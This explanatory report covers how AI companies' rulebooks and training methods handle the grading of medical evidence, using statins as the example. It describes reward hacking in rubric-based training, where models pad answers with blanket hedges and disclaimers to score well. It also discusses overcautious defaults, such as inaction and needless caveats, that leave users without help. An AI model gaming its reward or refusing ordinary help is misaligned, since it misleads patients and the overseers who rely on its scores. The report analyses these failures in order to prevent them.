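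When people disagree on a question, OpenAI wants the model to describe the significant views fairly and give each one attention in proportion to its support. This stops a chatbot from giving a fringe theory about cholesterol the same weight as cardiology. The rule is less useful when two respected guideline bodies disagree, because OpenAI doesn't explain how to measure support. Counting the organisations behind each statin guideline would favour the cardiologists eleven to one, but that count doesn't measure the quality of the evidence. Constantin reports that under the newest edition the model can take a side when asked, so a user who asks which body is right may get an answer.

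### The ban that wasn't

OpenAI's usage policies are a separate document for the people and businesses that use its models. An update on 29 October 2025 prohibited them from using the service to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The betting platform Kalshi then posted on X that ChatGPT would no longer provide health or legal advice.

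Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied on X that this was "not true". Singhal wrote that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would continue to help people understand health information, and that the policy on medical advice was not new. The previous version included a similar restriction, which required a qualified professional to review tailored medical advice.

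The misreading is understandable. The two documents can be reconciled by reading the policy as restricting what customers do with the model, and the Model Spec as governing how the model answers. A company that used ChatGPT to send patients treatment plans with no doctor involved would break the policy, but a person asking about their own dizziness would not, because they aren't advising anyone. The word "tailored" has become awkward, though, now that users can connect their medical records, because an answer that takes account of a person's blood tests and prescriptions is tailored in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's position therefore depends on a distinction between personalised information and personalised advice that its users may not notice.

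### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic comes closer to addressing evidence. Its constitution asks Claude to be calibrated, which means holding each belief as confidently as the evidence and sound reasoning justify, even when this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Claude should also avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

If asked about statins after 75, a chatbot that deferred to official bodies would only repeat the Task Force's I statement, its rating for insufficient evidence. A calibrated chatbot would add what the STAREE trial has found since. The instruction also matters when politics affects an official body's advice, as critics say has happened with US vaccine recommendations.

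When Claude disagrees with a guideline panel, a user can't easily tell whether it has noticed a new trial or made a mistake. The panel spends months reviewing trials and publishes its reasons, whereas Claude may form its view in seconds. Anthropic asks Claude to be open about its reasoning, which helps, but doesn't require it to name the body it disagrees with or state the grade that body gave. Calibration is also only part of what a patient needs, because Claude could be exactly as confident as it should be about a statin's benefit and still be wrong to tell someone to take it.

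Anthropic is as worried about too much caution as about too little. In Claude's constitution, it counts needless caveats and refusals based on unlikely harms as failures, and it wants Claude to give frank advice that fits the person's situation. It describes more specific guidelines on medical advice as a way to correct Claude if it is too conservative. Those guidelines could contain detailed instructions on evidence, but readers couldn't infer those instructions from the constitution.

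### Google, Microsoft and health products

In its policy guidelines for the Gemini app, Google instead says that Gemini should avoid medical information that conflicts with scientific or medical consensus or with evidence-based practice. A consensus standard is easier to check than calibration, and it guards against a model reaching eccentric conclusions through its own reasoning. But it works badly where no consensus exists. It may also lag behind the research, because a consensus, like a guideline, takes time to reflect a new trial. A model could cite the standard to support either the old or the new answer on statins after age 75.

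Constantin mentions that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. Consumer health products tend to come with promises about data. OpenAI's launch announcement for Health in ChatGPT mainly covers connecting records, privacy, user control and physicians' work to improve answers. These matter to users, but someone choosing between health products would also want to know which guidelines each one follows and what it does when those guidelines are out of date.

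### Fixed rules or trained judgement

These differences reflect a disagreement about how to guide a model. A company can write specific rules, or it can train the model to have good judgement and trust it to decide what each situation requires. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as an attempt to shape character, and thinks the October 2026 revision made the two documents more different.

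OpenAI favours written rules mostly because it thinks people would find it harder to predict a model that derived the right behaviour from general principles each time. It also considers that approach impractical, though possible in theory. Written defaults also give businesses something definite to change. OpenAI's political reason is that it prefers a clear chain of command to models that decide for themselves what is good for society.

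Anthropic objects that rules can't anticipate every situation and do damage when a model follows them where they don't serve their purpose. It accepts that rules are more transparent, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. In one of its examples, which is close to medicine, a company trains a model always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this doesn't help the person. Anthropic fears that the model may learn the broader lesson that protecting itself matters more than meeting the needs of the person it is talking to.

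Both approaches have drawbacks in medicine. If a rule requires a chatbot to describe the evidence on statins after age 75 as insufficient, every user gets the same answer. That answer has been wrong since the STAREE trial, and it will stay wrong until someone edits the rule. But an auditor could find the rule in minutes, see that it was out of date and fix it.

A model that relied on judgement might take account of STAREE as soon as it came across the trial. It might equally change its advice because of a small, badly run study or a user's persistent arguing, and an auditor would struggle to tell which had happened. Two patients with the same history could also get different advice. Some variation is unavoidable, since even trained GRADE raters following written steps disagree. But those raters have to record their reasons, so someone else can find where they diverged.

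Rules can also be too cautious. Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules, the model was to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflicted. That is reasonable when an answer might help someone build a weapon, but in medicine inaction is often the riskier choice. A person with chest pain who gets no answer may wait at home. This default shouldn't apply to ordinary health questions, because the rule on regulated advice sits below the root level, but a cautious model could apply it too broadly.

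OpenAI and Anthropic are closer in practice than their philosophies suggest. OpenAI now wants its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Anthropic keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, none of which concerns everyday medical questions. Neither company has written a specific rule on how to present evidence of differing quality, so both leave this to their models' judgement.

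### Where the law draws the line

The line between information and advice comes partly from law. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of its Model Spec. This kind of caution need not depend on the evidence. Because doctors need a licence to recommend treatment, a company may want its model to hedge even about a treatment that works extremely well.

In the United States, states license doctors, and a chatbot can't hold a licence. A California law, in force since January 2026, also forbids AI products from implying that they have one. Under federal law, software can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.

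Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. The FDA explains the exemption in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information. The law gives clinical practice guidelines as an example.
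- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's 2026 revision is less strict about software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 version, such software generally fell outside the exemption because it didn't offer the professional a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

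The fourth condition is a legal reason to show evidence grades in a tool for clinicians. If "start a statin" comes with "Task Force, 2022, grade B" and a link to the trials, a doctor can check the recommendation instead of having to trust the software.

Products for patients don't qualify for the exemption, because its third condition requires the user to be a health professional. They may still escape regulation if they offer only general information, or if the FDA considers the risk too low to enforce its rules. Whether a product is regulated therefore depends largely on what its maker intends, which helps explain why OpenAI said at launch that its health product was not for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA can also consider how a company designs and markets a product, so a disclaimer alone doesn't determine whether the product is regulated.

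The law separates products by purpose and audience, with little regard for the quality of the evidence. A chatbot that wrongly tells everyone that statins are useless after 75 may be providing general information, while one that correctly calculates a patient's risk, finds the right recommendation and reports its grade is closer to being a medical device. A company that thought only about its legal exposure would prefer vague answers, which obscure the differences between strong and weak evidence.

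### What the documents leave out

Neither the 2025 editions of the Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution uses GRADE's four levels of certainty or any equivalent scale for medical evidence. They don't distinguish strong recommendations from conditional ones. They also contain no procedure for handling conflicting guidelines, such as naming both issuing bodies and comparing the dates of their evidence. Constantin's and Newsroom America's accounts of the October 2026 Model Spec mention no such additions.

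Each document covers part of the gap. OpenAI's rule on uncertainty and Anthropic's on calibration both concern confidence, but a model could satisfy either by saying "probably" in the right places, without revealing whether the doubt comes from flawed trials or from its own memory. OpenAI's rule on balance applies to conflicting guidelines, but only in general terms. The documents cover strength of recommendation least. Both companies want to respect people's choices, but neither tells its model that guideline panels have already worked out which recommendations many informed patients would decline.

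The newest Model Spec arguably covers all this indirectly. According to Newsroom America, its value of care includes following relevant professional norms. Reporting how well evidence supports a treatment is one such norm in modern medicine. A model might make that connection unaided, but a tester would have little basis for faulting one that didn't.

The models may take evidence grades into account even though the public documents don't mention them. OpenAI acknowledges that the public Spec may not include every detail of its policies, and the physicians who review its models' answers may well reward answers that report a grade correctly. Outsiders can't tell from the published text whether the physicians do this.

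## Turning a grade into an instruction

OpenAI and Anthropic let their models decide how to present evidence of differing quality. A developer who wants more consistent behaviour has to write down what the chatbot should do with a given grade of evidence, and how a reviewer could tell if it didn't.

### The parts of a rule

A usable rule has a trigger, an action, wording, exceptions and a test. For someone whose statin recommendation carries the Task Force's C grade, these could be:

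- Trigger: the user asks about starting a statin, is aged 40 to 75, has no cardiovascular disease, has at least one risk factor, and has a ten-year risk of at least 7.5% but under 10%.
- Action: report that the Task Force advises doctors to offer the drug selectively, give the expected benefit in absolute terms, and ask how the user feels about taking a daily pill.
- Wording: name the Task Force, the year and the grade, and explain the grade in plain words. Don't say "you should take it" or "you don't need it".
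- Exceptions: if the user mentions symptoms such as chest pain, deal with those first. If the user has inherited high cholesterol, or an LDL ("bad") cholesterol above 190 mg/dL, explain that this recommendation doesn't cover them.
- Test: an answer breaks the rule if it tells the user what to do without asking about preferences, or if it stays the same when a tester changes the risk from 8% to 12%.

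The trigger takes the most care, because a recommendation can be correct and still not apply to the person asking. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how physicians built a Chinese test of medical models. The physicians didn't accept a guideline citation alone as proof that the advice applied to a case. They also checked the patient's age, medical history and medicines, the country and the version of the guideline, among other things. A chatbot will often lack some of these facts, so the rule should list the ones the chatbot has to ask for.

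Any number in a trigger needs a source too. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) reports that the cardiology societies' 2026 guideline tells doctors to estimate risk with a newer calculator, PREVENT, instead of the one the Task Force suggests. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026) puts PREVENT's estimates about 40% to 50% lower. Someone with a risk of 6% on PREVENT might therefore score 10% to 12% on the older calculator, which could put them in the Task Force's B group. The two guidelines differ less than their percentages do, and a rule that specifies "10% or more" without naming the calculator could lead to the wrong advice for this person.

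Because nobody could write a separate rule for every medical recommendation, it is more practical to write one general rule for each kind of grade. The chatbot can then take the population and the numbers from the guideline it retrieves.

### From grade to behaviour

The table below was made for this reference and is not part of GRADE. It covers recommendations in favour of a treatment. For a recommendation against one, the chatbot would do the same with the direction reversed. "Recommends" means that the chatbot passes on a guideline body's recommendation and names that body.

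| Certainty of evidence | Strong recommendation | Conditional recommendation | No recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Recommends the treatment and gives the main reason | Offers the options with their benefits and harms, then asks about preferences | Offers the options and asks about preferences |
| Moderate | Recommends the treatment and says that it probably helps | Offers the options, says what each probably does, then asks about preferences | Offers the options, says what each probably does, then asks about preferences |
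| Low | Recommends the treatment, admits that the evidence is weak and explains why the panel was still firm | Says that the benefit is unclear, offers the options, including no treatment, and asks about preferences | Says that the answer is unknown and describes what the studies suggest |
| Very low | Checks that it has read the grade correctly, then does the same as for low certainty | Says that the answer is unknown, reports the panel's suggestion as a judgement and asks about preferences | Says that the answer is unknown and helps the user decide without it |

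The strength of a recommendation mostly determines what the chatbot does, and the certainty of the evidence mostly determines how it words its claims. A chatbot with a single scale of confidence would push patients too hard when the evidence is good but the choice is close, as with chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer.

Strong recommendations based on evidence of low or very low certainty should be rare. A panel might make one when a patient could die without the treatment and there is no alternative. If a chatbot finds many of them, it is probably misreading the grades.

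The certainty in the table is GRADE's overall rating, but each claim keeps its own rating. A chatbot might therefore correctly say, in the same answer, that a drug reduces heart attacks and that it may cause a rare side effect.

USPSTF grades need their own short version of the table because they don't convert neatly into GRADE's categories. The chatbot can recommend a service graded A or B, offer options and ask about preferences for a C, advise against a D, and, for an I, say that the answer was unknown when the grade was issued. The USPSTF makes much the same distinctions in its announcement of the statin grades.

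### Standard phrases for certainty

The wording part of a rule doesn't have to be invented. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, published a set of standard phrases that combine the size of an effect with the certainty of the evidence. Here are the main ones, applied to a drug and heart attacks:

| Certainty | Moderate effect | Small but important effect | Little or no effect |
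|---|---|---|---|
| High | The drug reduces heart attacks | The drug reduces heart attacks slightly | The drug results in little to no difference in heart attacks |
| Moderate | The drug probably reduces heart attacks | The drug probably reduces heart attacks slightly | The drug probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | The drug may reduce heart attacks | The drug may reduce heart attacks slightly | The drug may result in little to no difference |
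| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

A writer chooses a column using the best estimate and ignores the confidence interval, because the certainty rating already accounts for it. Suppose the best estimate is that a treatment improves quality of life by 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2, and the smallest change patients notice is 1 point. At low certainty, the correct phrase is that the treatment "may increase quality of life". If the estimate were 0.3 points, the correct phrase would be that it "may have little to no effect". This rule stops a chatbot from treating an inconclusive result as proof that a treatment doesn't work.

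Santesso and colleagues tested candidate phrases in workshops and a survey. Nearly all respondents agreed that a statement should convey both the size and certainty of an effect, but they disagreed about words for low certainty. Some thought that "appears" sounded supernatural, and the group dropped it. The group had planned to revise anything that 40% of respondents rejected, but it kept "the evidence suggests" even though 57% had rejected a version with "suggests". "May" is probably the safer choice, although some respondents pointed out that it can mean "may or may not".

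Respondents also thought readers could misinterpret "we are uncertain", so the final phrase is "the evidence is very uncertain". A chatbot should make the same change, so that users don't think the model lacks information when the research itself is weak.

Most of the people surveyed were experts in research methods, and only 13% described themselves mainly as readers of reviews. Their approval shows that the phrases are accurate summaries, but it is weak evidence that patients understand them.

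### How readers take uncertainty

Randomised experiments with the public have had disappointing results. Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, gave more than 1,600 Germans a description of an invented tinnitus drug, Oroxil. Some read that studies "show" it "can" reduce tinnitus, and others read that studies "indicate" it "may". In the first group 15% thought the benefit was proven, compared with 11% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. About half of each group thought the drug might help, and the two groups were about equally willing to take it.

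Explaining the reasons for doubt didn't help much either. Fewer people saw a possible benefit when given three reasons, such as unpublished trials and small studies, than when given two (47% against 56%), but the results for three reasons and one didn't differ significantly.

Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, compared GRADE's wording with plainer language. They ran parallel trials in the United States and Norway, using a real study of whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. Readers had to judge how sure one could be of the benefit, and the correct answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure". The shares who got it right, among people who saw no margin of error, were:

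| Wording | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| No description of certainty | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 42% |
| Plain wording | 37% | 53% |

When the researchers combined the two trials, plain wording helped, though the difference in the Norwegian trial was uncertain on its own. The results for GRADE wording were inconclusive. Even with plain wording, almost two-thirds of the Americans got the answer wrong.

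The researchers also tested a margin of error (confidence interval). About 27% of the people who saw it picked the correct range, compared with 2% of those who didn't. But adding it to the plain wording led more readers to underestimate the strength of the evidence. For most patients, a chatbot could give a rounded estimate with a plain sentence about certainty, and give the interval only to those who ask.

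Büchter and colleagues suggest simplifying this for the public by describing both low and very low certainty as "unclear" and presenting effects only when certainty is at least moderate. That would prevent people from reading "may reduce" as a promise, but it would also hide the difference between a treatment with some promising trials and one with almost no research. A chatbot can keep the distinction in a full sentence, such as "A few studies suggest that it helps, but they are too weak for anyone to be sure." Büchter and colleagues also think putting the warning before the result might help, although they didn't test this.

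Clear wording has drawbacks. In both of Holst and colleagues' trials, readers found the plain version somewhat less helpful, and it made the decision feel harder. In *Evidence-based health information from the users' perspective*, a German study based on readers' comments, people responded to weak evidence with confusion, disappointment and sometimes mistrust. One asked why the text included unconvincing results at all. A company that trains its model on user ratings could therefore penalise the wording that informs people best.

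A general warning about the chatbot doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who read about the risks of using language models for health information trusted the models less on every measure than people who read no warning, but were no more or less confident in deciding when to use one. The experiment tested warnings about language models in general, and a model's expressed confidence in a single answer may work differently. If it has the same effect, routine hedging would reduce trust in well-supported advice as much as in guesses.

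### From relative risk to people

A phrase such as "reduces slightly" depends on absolute effects, so a chatbot has to be able to calculate them. It needs the starting risk, which is the chance of the event without treatment, and the relative risk from the trials:

- absolute reduction = starting risk × (1 − relative risk)
- number needed to treat = 1 ÷ absolute reduction

Suppose that 10 in 100 people will have a heart attack over ten years, and that a drug has a relative risk of 0.75. With the drug, 7.5 in 100 will have one. The absolute reduction is 2.5 in 100, or 0.025, and 1 ÷ 0.025 is 40, so doctors have to treat 40 people for one to benefit.

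Four of those 40 people would have a heart attack without the drug, and three would with it. The other 36 would not have one even without the drug. All 40 take the pills and risk side effects.

The same relative risk can require different phrases depending on the starting risk. In an example from Santesso and colleagues, a relative risk of 0.84 means three fewer hip fractures per 1,000 people at a low starting risk and 32 fewer per 1,000 at a starting risk ten times higher. They consider the first effect small and the second moderate to large. A chatbot therefore can't choose the right phrase until it knows the user's starting risk.

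Reviewers following the sixth Core GRADE paper should report relative and absolute effects together, with the certainty for each outcome, according to HIFA's *BMJ* (2025), a summary on a health information forum. The chatbot should give patients the absolute numbers first, because people understood them better in earlier trials cited by Holst and colleagues. It should also give the time period, since "2 in 100" means little without it.

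### Three replies about statins

The replies below apply these rules to three people with no history of cardiovascular disease. The first two replies are based on the calculator the Task Force suggests and on the assumption that the effect seen in trials lasts ten years.

A 60-year-old smoker with a ten-year risk of 12% asks whether to start a statin:

> The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a statin for people at your level of risk (grade B, 2022). Out of 100 people like you, about 12 would have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years without a statin, and about 9 would with a statin. In trials, people on statins had no more muscle pain than people on a placebo. It's still your decision. A doctor can check your risk and go through any reasons for you to avoid the drug. Stopping smoking would also lower your risk. Is there anything about taking a statin that worries you?

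A 52-year-old with high blood pressure and a ten-year risk of 8% asks the same question:

> Whether to take a statin depends on what matters to you. The US Preventive Services Task Force says doctors should offer statins selectively to people at your level of risk, because the benefit is smaller (grade C, 2022). Out of 100 people like you, about 8 would have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years without a statin, compared with about 6 with one. For the other 98, taking a pill every day wouldn't change whether they had one. US cardiology societies use a different risk calculator and may be more willing to recommend treatment. How would you feel about taking a daily pill for that chance of benefit?

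A healthy 78-year-old asks too:

> In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force said there wasn't enough evidence to recommend for or against starting a statin at your age (grade I). That didn't mean statins don't work. Since then, a large trial called STAREE has tested them in people aged 70 or over. Over about six years, 27 fewer people in every 1,000 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. The trial found no clear difference in deaths from cardiovascular disease, or in how long people lived without dementia or lasting disability. Muscle, liver and diabetes-related problems were more common on the drug. Do you take other medicines? How much would avoiding a heart attack or stroke matter to you compared with the side effects?

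The first reply starts with a recommendation and the second with a choice. Neither says that statins "probably" reduce heart attacks, because the Task Force's "moderate certainty" applies to the net benefit, not to the evidence on heart attacks.

In the last reply, the chatbot reports the old grade and the new trial separately. It doesn't say that the evidence is now "high certainty" or that the grade should be a B, because those judgments are a panel's job. It also asks about other medicines, which could change the balance of benefits and harms for an older person more than any trial average.

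### From rule to training signal

A developer can put rules like these in a system prompt. To train a model to follow them, the developer needs a way to score the model's answers, such as a rubric. A rubric typically lists the scoring criteria and describes what passes or fails each one, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026).

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) explains how a rubric becomes a reward. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. A second model, the verifier, decides whether each criterion describes the answer. Ignoring minus signs, the answer earns the weight of each good thing it does and each bad thing it avoids. Its score is the total it earns divided by the sum of all the weights, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Training then makes high-scoring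 answers more likely.

Researchers already do this for health. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes models trained on 4,000 examples from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

If physicians' opinions determine the rewards, a model may learn their habits along with their knowledge. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, warn that HealthBench could build in regional biases and the quirks of individual doctors. They propose linking each criterion to a specific version of a clinical practice guideline and giving more weight to criteria backed by better evidence. They would also let context override the usual score, presumably for patients or places that the guideline doesn't fit.

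This example uses invented weights to show how evidence weighting could work. A 60-year-old asks how to avoid a heart attack. The physicians who wrote the rubric award 5 points for mentioning statins and 5 for mentioning a supplement that one of them favours, and deduct 4 for promising that a treatment will work. Suppose the evidence for statins is of high certainty, so mentioning them still earns all 5 points, while the evidence for the supplement is of very low certainty, so mentioning it earns only a fifth of its points.

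| Criterion | Physicians' weight | Evidence-adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions statins | 5 | 5 |
| Mentions the supplement | 5 | 1 |
| Promises that a treatment will work | −4 | −4 |

Under the physicians' weights, an answer that mentions only statins and promises nothing scores (5 + 4) ÷ 14, or 0.64. An answer that mentions only the supplement and promises nothing gets the same score, so training would treat the two as equally good. With the adjusted weights, the statin answer scores (5 + 4) ÷ 10, or 0.90, and the supplement answer scores (1 + 4) ÷ 10, or 0.50. If the statin answer also promised success, it would lose 4 points and score 5 ÷ 10, or 0.50.

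This adjustment would do harm if it applied to every criterion. In 2022, the most important thing to tell a healthy 78-year-old about statins was that the evidence was insufficient. A scheme that reduced the weight of every criterion connected with weak evidence would have given a chatbot almost no credit for saying so. The adjustment should apply only to claims that a treatment works, and criteria for describing the evidence honestly should keep their full weight.

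*GAPS* (2025) similarly criticizes HealthBench for having no formal link between its rubrics and the hierarchy of medical evidence. *GAPS* generates its own rubrics from guidelines using GRADE. But physicians' criteria may follow guidelines more closely than this criticism implies. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, checked 985 clinical criteria from HealthBench Professional, a related set of rubrics, against guidelines. Guideline text supported 881 of the criteria (89%) and contradicted 28. Another 67 had no basis in the guideline cited, and for the remaining nine the guideline noted a lack of evidence or consensus. However, a criterion that matches a guideline can still carry the wrong weight, because the match doesn't show how good the guideline's evidence is.

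Zhao and colleagues have built much of what Mutisya and colleagues proposed, but for testing models rather than training them. Zhao's team linked every criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a dated source, and matched the wording to the certainty of the evidence, so that "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" are different claims. It records certainty and strength in separate fields. The team can find the criteria affected when a guideline changes, though it hasn't yet tried this across successive versions.

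Guidelines can also be used to train models. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) describes the development of GUIDER, in which models were rewarded for following a guideline's steps as well as for reaching the right answer. Both accuracy and guideline adherence improved. The training material came mainly from cancer guidelines, and other models did some of the marking, so clinicians still need to check the results. A model that follows a guideline's steps may still present its advice too firmly.

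### What goes wrong

Blanket hedging is the easiest failure to train into a model by accident. If a rubric rewards any mention of uncertainty, a model can earn the points by adding "but the evidence is limited" to every answer. Users then learn nothing from the phrase, because it appears whether the evidence is good or bad.

In the medical and science rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, about 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. A model could satisfy some safety criteria with standard disclaimers. After a model was trained on the medical rubrics, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78%. The new answers were more complete but also longer and less accurate. The main experiments used a small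 model, so the size of the effect may differ in a large commercial one.

Rule writers can counter hedging with a pair of criteria, one that rewards expressions of doubt when certainty is low and one that penalises added doubt when certainty is high. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, has a separate criterion for handling evidence that is still changing and heavily penalises safety failures. A tester can also ask the chatbot pairs of questions that differ only in the quality of the evidence and check that the wording of its answers changes.

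Grades also get lost when a chatbot shortens its answer. "The drug may reduce heart attacks" easily becomes "the drug reduces heart attacks" when a user asks for a one-line summary. Earlier trials cited by Holst and colleagues found that people tend to assume evidence is good if nobody mentions its quality, so readers are unlikely to notice the loss.

An automated marker may miss the omission of a certainty word too. Mahmoud and colleagues examined cases where verifiers had wrongly given credit, and in about 17% of them the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier. A separate criterion for the certainty word would make its omission harder to overlook. The word should also be in the same sentence as the claim, so that a summary is less likely to drop it.

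A product can show clinicians the grade in a label beside the answer, where it stays visible however short the answer becomes. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, has a feature called EvidenceGrade that rates evidence using a method built on GRADE, according to Fierce Healthcare. The label should make clear whether software or a guideline panel produced the rating, because the two are not equivalent.

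False precision is harder to spot because the arithmetic may be correct. For the 60-year-old smoker, multiplying the starting risk by the trials' relative risk gives 8.64%, but reporting that figure implies much more precision than the evidence supports. Given the trials' confidence interval, the number of people who must be treated for one to benefit could range from 23 to 44, even before allowing for errors in the risk calculator. A better answer is that treatment would help about 3 in 100 people with the same starting risk.

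GRADE's certainty levels are ordered categories without percentages, so a chatbot that turns "moderate certainty" into "75% sure" has made the number up.

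## Giving the model the right recommendation and its grade

A rule such as "if the grade is C, offer the options" only works if the chatbot has the right grade. If the chatbot wrongly takes the Task Force's grade for statins in 78-year-olds to be a C, it could follow the rule exactly and still mislead the user. The developer can rely on what the model learned in training, or supply the recommendation and its grade when the user asks a question. Research so far favours supplying them, although models also mishandle text they are given.

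### What models remember about grades

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested whether models can identify how strong the evidence for a medical claim is. The study used 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, and 45,134 short claims, 20,611 of which had a grade on a four-level scale from high to very low.

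Tayebi Arasteh tested each model in two ways. The first was to prompt it to grade the evidence behind each claim. The second was to record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, at the end of each claim. Tayebi Arasteh trained a simple statistical estimator on 14,425 of the claims to predict grades from these numbers, then used it to predict the grades of 3,093 others.

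When asked directly, the median model gave the right grade 22% of the time, slightly worse than picking one of the four grades at random. Eight worked examples didn't help, though that comparison excludes six models that gave no usable grades without examples. The estimator gave the right grade about 47% of the time.

That 47% is slightly below the 48.5% that a program would have scored by always answering "low", because almost half of the test claims had that grade. A fairer measure is whether higher predicted grades went with higher true grades. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the estimator scored 0.34 and the models' stated grades scored −0.03. The activations therefore contained some information about the grade that was almost entirely missing from the stated grades.

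The information came largely from vocabulary. A program that only counted words and word fragments in the claims predicted the grades better than the estimator did. It scored 78.9, against a median of 71.8 for the estimator, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Adding the activations to the word counts didn't improve the prediction for any of the 22 models. An estimator trained on two grading systems did no better than chance on a third. The smallest model also had the most readable activations, which would be odd if the activations reflected an understanding of evidence.

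The labels are a weakness of the study. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of trial reports, and each described a single trial's result. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials by an automated score for risk of bias and labelled the top band moderate, the middle band low and the bottom band very low. No panel had graded the trials, and an expert who saw only one sentence about a trial could hardly have guessed its band.

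Only 122 claims came from the Task Force. For these, the study converted grades A, B and C to high, moderate and low certainty, and both D and I to very low. But a C means the benefit is small, and the certainty of the evidence can still be moderate. A model that correctly answered "moderate" in such a case would have been marked wrong, so the scores may understate the models' knowledge. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the study included no closed commercial models. Tayebi Arasteh also accepts that better prompts or some extra training might improve the same models' grading.

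A test of a commercial model was a little more encouraging. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) turned the abstracts of 8,533 Cochrane reviews into questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the right one of five labels for the quality of the evidence 38.8% of the time. That is better than guessing, but a rule that depends on that label would still go wrong in about three cases out of five.

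GPT-5 did worst where the review had found too little evidence to answer the question. It recognised only 37% of these cases, and when it did say there was no evidence, it was right 30% of the time. A user asking about statins after 75, based on the evidence as it stood in 2022, would have needed GPT-5 to recognise that the evidence was insufficient. GPT-5 also did better when the research was well known, answering 79% of questions correctly when the review had many citations and 59% when it had few.

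Models seemed to do much better on American Heart Association guidelines. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, was 94% accurate in judging whether evidence supported a recommendation. Its mistakes were concentrated among class 2b recommendations, the weakest positive class. It also tended to rate level A evidence above level C, but only by about half a point on a five-point scale.

However, the model had the recommendation's text, and cardiology panels use set phrases for each class, such as "is reasonable" for class 2a. The model may have inferred the grade from the phrase, much as Tayebi Arasteh's word counter did. A patient's question, such as "should I take a statin?", contains no such phrase.

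### Recognising, naming and applying a recommendation

A model also has to know which recommendation applies. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, built a test called CPGBench from 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025. They came from nine countries and regions and two international organisations, and contained 32,155 recommendations. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies it to a patient. Eight other models, or in one case the same one, then had three tasks:

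- Recognising: the model reads the whole conversation and lists any clinical recommendations in it.
- Naming: the model gives the title of the guideline that each recommendation comes from.
- Applying: the model reads the conversation up to the point where the clinician would give the recommendation, and writes the next reply. A marker model, GPT-4o, checks whether the recommendation is in it.

| Model | Recognised | Named | Applied |
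|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

Tan and colleagues interpret the difference between the first and last columns as a gap between knowing guidelines and using them. This probably overstates what the models know, because the recognition task shows them the recommendation, and a careful reader could pass without already knowing it. The application task is closer to what a chatbot does, and scores on it were no better where mistakes are most dangerous. GPT-5 applied 61% of the 6,632 recommendations whose omission could cause severe harm within hours or days.

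The application scores are somewhat rough. Each conversation tests for one recommendation in one reply, but a sensible clinician might ask another question first. Human reviewers checked a sample of replies and gave about 44% of them half marks, but the marker model had to count each of these as a pass or a fail. The reviewers and the marker agreed well on the clearer cases.

The naming scores are the most worrying for a rule about grades, because a chatbot that can't identify the guideline can't reliably report whose grade it is giving or how old that grade is. Recalling a title from memory is hard, and many doctors would fail too, but a doctor can look it up, whereas a model may invent one. Developers should therefore have the chatbot copy the issuing body, title and date from a stored record.

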